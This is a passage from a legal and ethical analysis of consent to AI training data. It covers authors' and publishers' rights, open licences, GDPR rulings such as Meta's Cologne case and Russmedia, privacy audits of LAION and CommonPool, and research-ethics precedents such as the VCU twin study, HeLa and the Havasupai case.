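Only rightholders can reserve rights under Article 4(3), and many authors aren't rightholders. Pasquale and Sun use "creatives" and "copyright owners" interchangeably, though they concede in a footnote that many creatives have transferred their copyrights. They argue that copyright still helps these people, because the copyright's value partly determines what a publisher will pay for a book. That is a fair point about money, but the payment doesn't give the author a say in whether anyone trains on the book.

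American law treats the employer as the author of what employees write as part of their jobs, so a staff reporter has no copyright in her articles to license or reserve. In Germany the copyright stays with the person who created the work, but she can grant an employer such wide rights of use that the employer controls its use in practice.

Countries differ on whether one co-author can license a work without the other's agreement. In the United States, one co-author can normally grant a non-exclusive licence to a novel without asking the other, provided she shares the proceeds. In Germany, she generally needs the other's agreement, which he may not withhold in bad faith. One co-author's licence could therefore be enough for a developer to train on the novel in the United States but not in Germany.

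Permission is harder to get for music because a recorded song usually involves one copyright in the composition and separate rights in the recording, and each may have several owners. In July 2026, the regional court in Munich prohibited a developer from copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth to train a music-generating model without the claimant's consent (LG München I, 2026). The claimant had assembled its rights over AI uses through separate agreements with composers and their co-authors. A developer who wanted permission for a million songs would have to find someone who had already assembled these rights for each song, or do it themselves.

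### When publishers sell training rights

An author who assigns her copyright to a publisher also hands over the power to consent to AI training. Many academics discovered this in 2024. In May, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay an initial $10 million for access to its content. Authors complained that nobody had told them and that they could not refuse. The publisher Wiley also sold training rights without letting authors opt out, but Cambridge University Press asked its authors to opt in.

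Taylor & Francis and Wiley could sell AI training rights because academic authors commonly sign away their copyright, or grant an exclusive licence, as a condition of publication. That may well be enough legally, but it is weak evidence that the authors agreed to training, since most of them signed before anyone was offering to buy such rights. The publishers didn't find out who would have refused. Many authors would probably have agreed, because academics earn little or nothing from their articles and mostly want people to use them.

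In November 2024 HarperCollins, which publishes for the general public, asked some non-fiction authors for permission to license their older books to a technology company for AI training. It offered them $2,500 per title for a three-year licence and would keep the same amount itself. Each author could decline. HarperCollins may have had to ask, because contracts for general-interest books tend to list the formats a publisher may sell and leave other rights with the author. Authors' groups argue that the listed formats do not cover AI training.

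HarperCollins came closer to obtaining valid consent than the academic publishers did. The authors knew the fee and the length of the licence, and if they refused, they lost only the fee. The main weakness was that HarperCollins did not publicly name the developer. An author who would license her book to one AI company but not another needs to know which company would receive it.

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* divides money between authors and publishers, neither of whom Anthropic had asked for permission. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had copied. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had dismissed X's complaint the year before, ruled that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library from pirate sites was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. It had downloaded more than seven million files,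 but many were duplicates, and the settlement covered only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office.

The settlement included both legal owners of the right to copy a book and *beneficial* owners, such as authors who have transferred that right in return for royalties. When an author and a publisher both had an interest in a general-interest or university press book, the default was an equal split, but they could use a different one if their contract called for it. Educational books had no default because their contracts vary too much. The equal split sensibly avoids half a million arguments over old contracts, but it doesn't settle who may license future training.

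Anthropic paid to end claims about its past conduct, not to buy permission for that round, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Rightholders who did nothing gave up those claims, while those who opted out kept the right to sue separately. Opting out of the settlement therefore did not tell a developer to stop training. The distinction mattered in November 2025, when a law firm was running advertisements that urged authors to opt out. The Authors Guild condemned the campaign in *Predatory Opt-Out Scheme ClaimsHero Targets Anthropic Settlement Participants* (2025).

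### Open licences

Some authors have already given permission to everyone through a Creative Commons licence, as Stack Overflow's contributors did. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, publishes several such licences, all of which allow copying and sharing with credit. Authors can add conditions. *NonCommercial* excludes uses aimed mainly at commercial advantage, *NoDerivatives* forbids sharing altered versions, and *ShareAlike*, which is part of Stack Overflow's licence, requires adaptations to be shared under the same terms. Creative Commons also offers CC0, which lets authors give up their copyright as far as the law allows.

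The most permissive licence, which requires only credit, allows copying for commercial training. The duty to credit applies when someone shares the work, so a developer who copies a photograph internally need not name the photographer. The duty may apply if the developer later publishes the dataset or the model produces something close to the photograph. How ShareAlike applies to AI depends on whether a model is itself an adaptation of the works it was trained on, which is unsettled.

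A NonCommercial condition may not prevent commercial training, though many authors surely intend it to. By their terms, the licences apply only where a user needs copyright permission, so a developer can ignore the condition if fair use or the European text and data mining exception allows the copying. An author in the EU who wants to keep companies from training on her NonCommercial photographs would be wise to add a separate reservation of rights.

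An open licence is a much better form of consent than a platform's terms of service. The author chooses it deliberately, and a short summary tells her that strangers may reuse her work, in most cases commercially. Still, someone who chose a licence for holiday photos in 2008 was probably thinking of bloggers and Wikipedia rather than AI training. She can stop offering the licence, but people who already have copies may keep using them under its terms.

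### Facts, style and the people in the picture

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas. In Like Company's case, Szpunar applies this to news. A publisher can object when a chatbot closely follows an article's wording, but not when it reports the same events in other words.

Copyright doesn't protect style either, which disappoints many of the artists who complain about AI. Suppose a developer trains a model on an illustrator's drawings, and customers then use it to get new pictures in her style instead of hiring her. Her copyright lets her object to the copying for training where no exception applies, but not to the imitation of her style. If a dozen artists who imitate her license their own drawings, the developer can train on those instead and get much the same result without her permission.

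Copyright gives the people depicted in a work no say over its use unless they also made or own it. In 2007 Virgin Mobile used a photograph of Alison Chang, a Texas teenager, in an Australian advertising campaign. Her church youth counsellor had taken it and put it on the photo-sharing site Flickr under a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use. The licence gave Virgin the photographer's permission, but nobody had asked Chang. Her family sued, but a Texas court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction over the Australian company, and did not decide whether Virgin also needed her consent.

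## The subject's case: privacy, data protection and likeness

Virgin Mobile used a photograph of Alison Chang in an advertisement. She did not own the photograph, but her family complained because it showed her face. The case for letting subjects decide about AI training starts from the same idea, that a picture of a person or a sentence about her can affect her life no matter who made it or where it is stored. On this view, she keeps a claim over it that the author can't license away.

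Germany adopted a similar position after a scandal. In 1898 two photographers slipped into the room where Otto von Bismarck, the former chancellor, lay dead, and tried to sell a picture of the body. His family won in court because the men had trespassed, but that argument would have failed if they had taken the picture from the street. A 1907 statute filled this gap. It prohibits distributing or publicly displaying a person's portrait without that person's consent, with exceptions for subjects such as contemporary history.

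One reason to give the people depicted a say in AI training is that they bear the consequences. When a chatbot repeats a private phone number, the calls go to the number's owner, not to the forum user who posted it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information in settings with their own expectations, and that moving it to a different setting can wrong them even if it was never secret and no harm follows. A woman who tells her colleagues about an operation hasn't agreed to her insurer learning of it.

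Training is a hard case whether the subject's argument rests on harm or on control. A model that learns from one face among billions may never produce anything like it. If only harm matters, the subject can complain about leaks and imitations but not about training that leads to neither. If control matters for its own sake, a developer wrongs her by training on her face without asking, even if the model never reproduces it. EU data protection law comes closer to the second view, although it lets other people's interests outweigh her control.

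### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers *personal data*, which means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A recognisable face is personal data, and so is a chat message about a named friend's illness, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is public. The duties fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use the data. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, such as keeping family photographs on a laptop, but the exemption does not cover a company that trains on those photographs.

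A controller needs one of six legal grounds. The most familiar is consent, which Article 4(11) defines as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of the subject's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The preamble rules out silence, inactivity and boxes ticked in advance. Article 7 requires the controller to be able to prove consent, keep the request separate from other terms, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Twitch therefore can't treat its default setting as consent from streamers who never touched it.

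A developer that has crawled a billion pages can't practically get this kind of consent, because it doesn't know who most of the people on those pages are. Developers usually rely instead on *legitimate interests*, under Article 6(1)(f). This lets a controller use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the subject's interests don't override that purpose.

In return, the subject can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Like the Spanish illustrator who can reserve her drawings against mining, the subject must act to stop a use that the law otherwise permits. But the illustrator needs no reason, and she at least knows that her drawings are online, whereas the subject may not know that pictures of her are.

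Article 9 is stricter. It prohibits using data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other sensitive matters unless a listed exception applies. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but legitimate interests is not. Another exception covers data that the subject has "manifestly made public". A streamer who describes her own diagnosis on air has probably done that, but if a viewer types her friend's diagnosis into the chat, the friend has not.

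### People in other people's posts

Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises many of the big American technology companies in Europe, asked the European Data Protection Board in 2024 how these rules apply to AI. The Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, answered that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that legitimate interests can justify training, but only after a three-step test in each case.

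The developer must first have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot. It must also need the personal data, so it cannot rely on this ground if a model trained without such data would work just as well. Finally, it must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. Much depends on what they could reasonably expect. The Board's considerations include where the data came from, whether it was public, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether people "are actually aware that their personal data is online at all".

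That last consideration ought to help people who appear in others' posts, and so should the Board's distinction between data a controller collects from the subjects and data it gets elsewhere. The message about the sick friend belongs in the second group, even though the viewer typed it straight into Twitch, because the friend didn't supply it.

A developer whose case looks weak on balance can add safeguards. The Board suggests replacing names with invented ones, leaving time between collecting data and training on it so that people can object, and offering an opt-out that needs no reason. It also suggests skipping websites that refuse crawlers through robots.txt, so a host's refusal can protect the people described on its pages. Another suggestion is a list where people can identify themselves on particular sites and ask a developer not to collect their data there. Such a list is much more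 useful to someone with a username than to someone who appears under her first name in a cousin's blog.

The opinion cites an EU Court of Justice ruling on Article 9 but does not analyse the article itself. Under that ruling, if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the entire set unless an exception applies. Taken literally, that would make nearly any large web crawl unlawful in the EU.

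### Meta's training in Cologne

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on what adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU had posted publicly. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta began training four days later.

*German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the reasoning. The judges accepted that Meta had a real interest in building an assistant, and that anonymised data would produce a worse one. They found that people who posted after 26 June 2024, the date Meta had announced for the start of training, could expect Meta to use their posts. The court couldn't establish that people who posted earlier had the same expectation, but those people could object or make their posts private.

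The court said that people who appeared in someone else's post could do neither, but it still ruled against them. It considered the interference with their rights slight, any specific disadvantage unlikely, and Meta's interest highly significant. It relied partly on the AI Act, in which EU legislators had said they wanted Europe to lead in trustworthy AI. The reasoning is uncomfortable because the chance to object helped to justify using Facebook users' older posts, yet its absence made no difference for everyone else. Mondaq adds that the court reached this result even though the posts may include data about minors.

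Meta's safeguards counted partly in its favor. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, a German news report, the company had credibly described breaking up names, telephone numbers, addresses and similar details in the training data, but it did not obscure faces.

The court went further on sensitive data. In its view, someone who posts about her own health on a public account has manifestly made that information public. If she posts about another person's health, the Article 9 prohibition applies only once that person asks for the information to be removed. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, explains that the judges feared a broad reading of Article 9 would defeat the aims of the AI Act, which acknowledges that generative models need huge amounts of data.

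Their worry is serious, given how much a literal reading would prohibit. But Article 9 doesn't mention any request. The court in effect turned a prohibition into an opt-out, and left the opting out to the person least likely to know about the post. The judges had doubts themselves and said they would refer the question to the EU Court of Justice in a full trial. Moos (2025), a German lawyer who sympathises with the attempt to limit Article 9, says the argument is on "thin ice" and notes that a higher court in Schleswig disagrees. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable". The decision is final only as an urgent ruling, and heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still bring full proceedings.

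In November 2025, the European Commission proposed legislation that would settle much of this. Its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital rules, would state in the GDPR that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. Developers would have to remove any they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in outputs. The proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and they often rewrite what the Commission proposes. As proposed, the friend would no longer need a reason to object, but she would still have to find out that her data was being used.

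### Russmedia and the duty to check

In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice took a much stricter approach in a case about publishing other people's sensitive data (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). The case concerned publi24.ro, a Romanian classified advertising site owned by Russmedia. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there saying that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. She had not agreed to any of it and said it was untrue. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

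A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award, reasoning that Russmedia merely hosted what its users wrote. A further court asked the EU judges about this reasoning, and they rejected it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-492/23* indicates that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with whoever placed it, because the public could see the data only through Russmedia's marketplace.

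The Court then held that, before publishing advertisements, a marketplace must identify those that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception in the GDPR applies. It must also take measures against the copying of such advertisements to other sites. The EU rule that shields hosts from liability for their users' content does not exempt it from these duties.

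This fits badly with the Cologne court's idea that the prohibition applies only after a request. The woman did make a request and Russmedia acted on it quickly, but the Court still held that the operator should have checked beforehand. Woods (2025), an emeritus law professor at Essex, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment* urges caution because the case involved such a severe breach of privacy. A site that sells advertisements can also hold one back while it checks, but a live chat with thousands of messages an hour can't. Still, the duty to prevent copying gives European hosts a privacy reason to keep scrapers out, a reason Judge Alsup found missing when X sued Bright Data.

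### Children's photographs and other people's résumés

How many people does this affect? Two investigations have looked inside public datasets, which is easier than looking inside a company's own.

Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding links to 170 identifiable photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, the dataset at issue in Robert Kneschke's lawsuit. One shows a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the file's metadata give both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Children or their relatives had posted some of the pictures on blogs and photo and video sites, in some cases a decade before LAION built the dataset, and few people seem to have seen them there.

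A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) described the same problem in another country. According to Information Age, the organisation found 190 photographs, including one of two small boys whose caption gives their full names, their ages and their preschool in Perth. Gizmodo Australia notes that schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded some of the photographs, and that one came from a YouTube video its owner had left unlisted so that only people with the link would find it.

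Human Rights Watch examined fewer than 6,000 entries, less than 0.0001 percent of LAION-5B. It reasonably concludes that there must be many more such photographs. But it doesn't say it sampled at random, so nobody can estimate the total from what it found.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B that pairs 12.8 billion web images with captions. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1 percent of it, about 12.8 million entries, used software to flag possible personal information, and checked the flagged items by eye. They found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

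To count résumés, the researchers ran a keyword search that turned up 3,634 images they could still download, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They kept only those that matched a real person's LinkedIn profile, or another public source, on at least three details. That left 168, from which they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. This is a minimum, because the search missed some résumés and many real people have no public profile to match.

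CommonPool's creators had tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and found 854 with human faces in which the original tool had detected none. That implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces across the dataset. Most of these faces were tiny and hard to recognise, but some were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

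Some of the résumés also contain other people's details, such as referees' telephone numbers, a father's name or children's dates of birth. Similarly, a patient's family history in a health study describes relatives who never enrolled. Even people who chose to appear may have had a narrow purpose in mind. One caption names a high school student at an LGBTQ event. The student had given a newspaper interview and sent in the photograph, which is good evidence of consent to the article but almost no evidence of consent to training.

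Hong and colleagues argue that developers who scrape the web indiscriminately can't rely on the exemptions for "publicly available" information in privacy laws such as California's and Oregon's. The exemptions depend on whether the controller had reason to believe that the person herself made the information public or that it came from widely distributed media, and a crawler doesn't check either. This argument is hard to rebut for a scanned passport on an image-hosting site, though courts may not accept it for every kind of page.

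### Parents who post

LAION confirmed that the Brazilian photographs were in its dataset and promised to remove them. It disputed that models could reproduce personal data verbatim. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, and that doing so was the best protection for the children. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION had removed some of the Australian and Brazilian photographs by September 2024.

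LAION had a point about future downloads, since people can't use its list of links to download a picture that has been removed from the website hosting it. But removal doesn't delete the copies that developers already hold, and getting a photograph's influence out of a trained model is harder than deleting those copies. A two-year-old also can't search a dataset, and a parent can't take down a picture that a school posted without telling her.

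A parent who photographs her son and posts the picture is its author, and she also normally makes decisions for him. As author she may license the photograph however she likes, but as his proxy she is supposed to act in his interests, which may differ from hers, particularly if she earns money from family videos. If the photograph also shows other people's children, such as guests at his birthday party, she has no authority to decide for them.

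Some countries have started to treat these roles separately. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to delete pictures of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest because their mother had not consented. Since 2024 French law has required parents to protect a child's image rights jointly and to involve the child in decisions, as far as age and maturity allow. If the parents disagree, a judge can forbid one of them to post images of the child without the other's permission.

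A parent's post is weak evidence of consent to AI training, even when she has full authority to decide for the child. She probably wanted relatives to see the picture. A parent deciding carefully on a child's behalf would want to know who might train on the picture and what their models could generate, and almost no parent knew that when posting a baby photograph in 2015. Human Rights Watch has already counted at least 85 girls in Brazil who said classmates had used AI tools to make sexually explicit fakes from their social media photographs. Those tools needed only a few pictures of each girl, so keeping the girls' pictures out of the training data would not have protected them from this abuse. It would still have respected their claim to control the pictures, and the case for banning such fakes doesn't depend on anyone's view of training.

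### Faces and voices

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some state laws protect faces and voices directly. The best known, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires private companies to get a written release before collecting someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, without proving any further harm.

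The statute excludes photographs, though courts have applied it to measurements that software takes from photographs. It therefore applied to Clearview AI, which copied billions of pictures from the web, computed a template of each face, and sold police forces a tool for finding a person's name from a snapshot. The people pictured had no dealings with Clearview, and many of the pictures had been posted by others. In 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of related claims that gives the people affected a 23 percent stake in Clearview's value. The stake was then estimated to be worth about $52 million, but the amount they receive depends on how well the company does.

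Clearview needed to measure each face to identify people. A developer that trains an image generator on ordinary portraits might not create a template of anyone's face, in which case the Illinois law might not apply.

Publicity rights have a similar limit. Many US states let a person stop others from using her name, picture or voice for commercial purposes. New York adopted its statute in 1903, after a young woman lost her lawsuit against a flour company that had put her portrait on its posters. These rights deal mainly with using someone's identity to sell things, which training doesn't obviously do. They work better against a model's output. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, recorded samples for anonymous buyers who said they were for research or internal tests. The actors later found that the company Lovo was selling imitations of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge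 in New York let their claims under the state's publicity statute proceed but dismissed most of their copyright and trademark claims.

Recent proposals also concentrate on imitations. In 2025, Denmark's government announced that it would amend copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. It planned for the change to take effect in March 2026. The NO FAKES bill, which American senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas. It would limit an adult's licence to ten years and require a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Those are sensible conditions for consent, but they apply only to replicas. Neither proposal would stop a developer from training a model on strangers' faces, as long as nobody used the model to imitate them.

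### Why a photographer's licence is not a release

Professional photographers have long treated the author's permission and the subject's as separate. The photographer licenses the copyright, while the person in the picture signs a *model release*, which allows others to use her image, typically in advertising. Picture agencies also sell photographs without releases, but label them for editorial use, meaning news and commentary. A developer that licenses an agency's editorial archive therefore gets permission from the photographers but not from the people shown.

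Open licences leave the same gap, because the current Creative Commons licences do not license publicity, privacy or similar rights. In 2019 IBM released a collection of about a million face pictures for research on making facial recognition fairer. It had taken them from Flickr, where photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licences, and added measurements of the faces. NBC News found that IBM had not told the photographers or the people in the pictures. The photographers could share their own work, but they could not agree to this use on behalf of the people they had photographed. Residents of Illinois sued under the biometric law.

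Even a signed release may not settle the question of consent. Many older releases permit any use in any medium, including media not yet invented, much like a platform's terms of service. A model who signed one in 2010 for a day's fee can hardly have imagined a generator that produces new faces and competes with her for work. In 2022, the agency Getty Images introduced a release that explicitly addresses AI and biometric data, which suggests that it saw a weakness in the older ones.

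### Would subjects veto journalism?

No legal system lets people refuse every use of information about them. If one did, a corrupt minister could refuse to appear in the newspapers. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to make exemptions for journalism where necessary. Publicity statutes commonly exempt news, and the German portrait law of 1907 has an exception for contemporary history.

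Refusing training is also a smaller step than refusing publication. If the minister keeps an article about his bribes out of a training set, anyone can still read the article. The objection becomes stronger as people come to rely on chatbots for news. Public figures have lawyers and reputations to manage, so they would probably object more often than private people, and models might end up containing less information about the people the public most needs to scrutinise.

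The right to object already offers a way to handle this because it involves weighing interests. A developer could argue that the public's interest in a minister's conduct is a compelling reason to keep the article, but would have a much weaker argument for keeping his daughter's medical history. The EU Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2014, when it let people ask search engines to remove links to pages about them but took into account the person's role in public life.

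Such a distinction is hard to apply to billions of documents, and developers will be tempted to filter by name. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Until the company fixed the error, the chatbot couldn't name anyone called David Mayer, whether or not he objected to being named.

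## Research ethics: consent checked by independent review

The right to object is of little use to someone who never finds out that a developer has her data. Medical research has faced this problem for decades. Patients can seldom judge a study's risks on their own, and researchers keep blood samples and records for years and use them in ways nobody foresaw. Many countries therefore require an independent committee to approve a study before it starts, in addition to the participants' consent.

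A participant can refuse for reasons no committee could guess, but she can't evaluate every later study that might use her sample. A committee can read the plans, ask for changes, and consider people whom nobody asked. Committees sometimes let a study go ahead without consent. A committee that does this is deciding that the study is safe and useful enough to do without the person's permission, and it needs good reasons for that decision. In Hohfeld's terms, it isn't exercising her power to release the researcher, because she never gave it that power.

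### The Common Rule

In 1972 newspapers revealed that US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to observe the disease. Two years later Congress required institutions that took federal health research money to set up review boards. Federal agencies adopted the present regulation in 1991 and revised it in 2017. It is called the Common Rule because many agencies share it, and it covers research that they conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each *institutional review board* to have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no other tie to the institution.

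The rule protects *human subjects*. A living person becomes one if a researcher gets information by dealing with her directly, or obtains, uses or generates *identifiable private information* about her. Information is private if, for example, she gave it for a particular purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily tell whose it is.

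Much of what developers crawl falls outside these definitions, since someone who tweets under her own name can't expect her tweets to stay private. Even identifiable private information is exempt when a researcher reuses it from a publicly available source, no matter who made it public. Suppose a university researcher downloads the Twitch message about a friend's illness from an open channel. Under EU data protection law, it would matter that the friend hadn't published the diagnosis herself, but under the Common Rule the researcher could probably use the message without asking her or going through a full review.

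For information that isn't public, a researcher can seek ordinary informed consent to one study, or *broad consent* to store identifiable information and use it in studies that nobody has designed yet. For broad consent, the researcher must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. If people won't be told about each study, the researcher must say so and warn them that they might have refused some of the studies if asked. A board then checks that a new study falls within what people agreed to. Terms of service that allow use "in any medium" don't include this warning, and no board checks later uses against them.

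A board may also waive consent altogether if five conditions hold:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up.
- The researcher could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable information, the researcher could not practicably do it with the identifiers removed.
- The waiver won't adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
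- Researchers tell people more afterwards, where appropriate.

If someone was asked for broad consent and refused, the board can't waive consent for storing or reusing their information.

### A father and his daughter's questionnaire

In the summer of 1998, a man opened a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his daughter, a participant in a long-running twin study. It came with questions about her parents and her twin, reportedly including whether her father had suffered from depression (van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues, 2026, *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*). The father complained to federal regulators that the study was collecting information about him without his consent.

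In January 2000 the regulators suspended all research on human subjects at the university. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003), an article for members of review boards, says the suspension affected more than a thousand studies. Amber reported in *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* that the studies were reinstated by the end of the month. But an independent board from Washington State took over approving the university's research and re-reviewed older studies (VCU News, *OPRR approves VCU’s revised MPA*, 2000), and the university had to send the regulators quarterly reports until that December.

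The regulators gave administrative reasons for the suspension, including the board's poor records of how it monitored studies. On the father's complaint, they concluded that the board should have considered whether relatives were human subjects and what risks they faced. According to the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2000), they also accepted his claim that the study had violated his privacy. But they did not rule that researchers need the consent of every relative a participant mentions.

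Geneticists were still alarmed. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) warned its members that enrolling every relative would make large family studies prohibitively difficult. It recommended that review boards waive relatives' consent instead, and advised that regulators would be satisfied if a board's minutes showed it had first discussed the risks to relatives. It also suggested that family history isn't strictly private, because relatives have already shared it with each other, and is only hearsay until someone checks the medical records.

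Neither suggestion is convincing. People tell their families things they wouldn't tell a university. Hearsay can also do as much damage as the truth. If a daughter wrongly reports that her father is depressed, he can't correct the error unless he knows about it.

Two federal bodies then tried to work out when a relative counts as a human subject, though neither produced binding policy. NIH, the government's medical research agency, recommended in *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001) that relatives count only when information about them is both private and readily identifiable. It thought that a label like "father" doesn't usually make someone readily identifiable, even if a determined person could work out who he is, and that what participants say about others as background to their own lives is generally not private. On that test, the Virginia father might not have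 been a subject. ASHG had pointed out that the same regulation could make a man identifiable simply as the father of an enrolled participant. ASHG's argument is stronger, at least for fathers, because the researchers knew who the daughter was and most people have only one father.

*Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research* points out that if a review board decides a relative is not a human subject, the federal rules may require neither her consent nor any protection of her information. To soften this, NIH recommended that researchers keep information about identifiable third parties confidential in any case.

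The National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002) took a more flexible approach. Merely mentioning someone does not make that person a research subject. Boards should consider how much information a study collects about third parties, how sensitive it is, and whether researchers can record it without revealing who they are. They should also consider whether counting the third party as a subject would harm the original participant. This last factor is important because a woman who wants to tell researchers about growing up with a violent father shouldn't need his signature first. Her account is about her own life as well as his, and many of the posts that developers collect are also about both the author and someone else.

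After the Virginia case, the University of Minnesota's board began to formally record waivers, which it had previously left implied. Cynthia Dunn, who had worked for the independent board that took over Virginia's reviews, admitted in *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* that one board could decide the same issue differently on different days. Marianne Elliott, a former federal regulator, suspected that the father was most upset because nobody had asked him.

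### Relatives who gave no sample

Unlike a questionnaire, which can leave out questions about parents, a participant's DNA sample always includes DNA she shares with hers. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without her knowledge. She died soon afterwards, aged 31, and laboratories have grown her cells, known as HeLa cells, ever since. In 2013 German researchers published the cells' full genome. None of her descendants had taken part, but the sequence could give clues to their risks of disease, and a bestselling book had made the family famous. The researchers withdrew the data when the family objected. Jeri Lacks Whye, a granddaughter, told Zimmer (2013) of the New York Times that the biggest concern was what the sequence would reveal about Lacks's children and grandchildren.

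The Common Rule gave the family little protection. Lacks was dead, so she no longer counted as a human subject, and the German researchers had sequenced her cells without taking anything from her descendants. NIH's director met the family three times over four months and reached an agreement with them. Researchers would have to apply for the genome data, and two relatives would sit on the six-member panel that reviewed applications (NIH, 2013). By December 2024, the panel had three family representatives and had evaluated 98 requests, according to *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD* (Graham and Jorgenson, 2024). NIH's director had approved 91 and refused one. Most of the others had failed because the applicants didn't answer questions.

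The panel may be stricter than its single refusal suggests. It asks applicants in advance whether their research is biomedical, whether it concerns the ancestry of the cells and whether they expect to sell anything, so people with unsuitable projects may not apply. The family also learns who is using the genome and why, while Twitch streamers cannot find this out about their streams.

The agreement has gaps, though. Under NIH's *Update to HeLa Cell Whole Genome Sequence Data Submission and Access* (2024), it applies to researchers who sequence the cells with NIH support and to anyone who wants the data from NIH's restricted databases. It doesn't cover a privately funded laboratory that sequences the cells itself. NIH also described the circumstances as unique because the family's identity is publicly known, and relatives of less famous donors have no seat on any panel.

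Researchers can now partly reconstruct the genes of a parent who never gave DNA, using those of the children and, if available, the other parent. Van de Weijer and colleagues examine this method, called *Mendelian imputation*. They argue that when only one parent's DNA is missing, the result is information about an identifiable person and normally requires that person's consent. In their view, what researchers should do without it depends on why it is missing. If the parent refused or withdrew, researchers should not reconstruct anything. If the parent never replied, a review board might accept the relatives' consent. If nobody contacted the parent, researchers should do so first. If they can't find out why consent is missing, they should assume the parent refused.

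Developers seldom make these distinctions. A crawler that collects a photograph of a woman does not record whether she would have agreed, has never heard of the developer, or asked the website months ago to take it down.

Van de Weijer and colleagues also describe two projects that used genetic data without people's consent. The Icelandic company deCODE combined genetic data from about 150,000 Icelanders with family trees to estimate the genes of close relatives who hadn't volunteered. Iceland's data protection authority refused to let it link these estimates to hospital records without consent, but later allowed analyses that didn't store the estimates. In Denmark, the iPsych project studied mental disorders using blood spots from newborns' heel-prick tests. An ethics committee waived consent in 2012, and only in June 2025, after criticism, did the people in the study receive a notice that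 they were in it and could opt out of future research. Denmark has a population register that made it possible to contact them, whereas a developer with a billion crawled pages has no addresses for the people whose data the pages contain.

### The Havasupai samples

People may sign a consent form and still not agree to what follows. In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began collecting blood from the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. The consent form referred to studying the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", but many members believed they were helping with diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Van de Weijer and colleagues write that these uses went beyond the members' original consent. A member found out about them in 2003 at a student's presentation at the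 university. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the blood.

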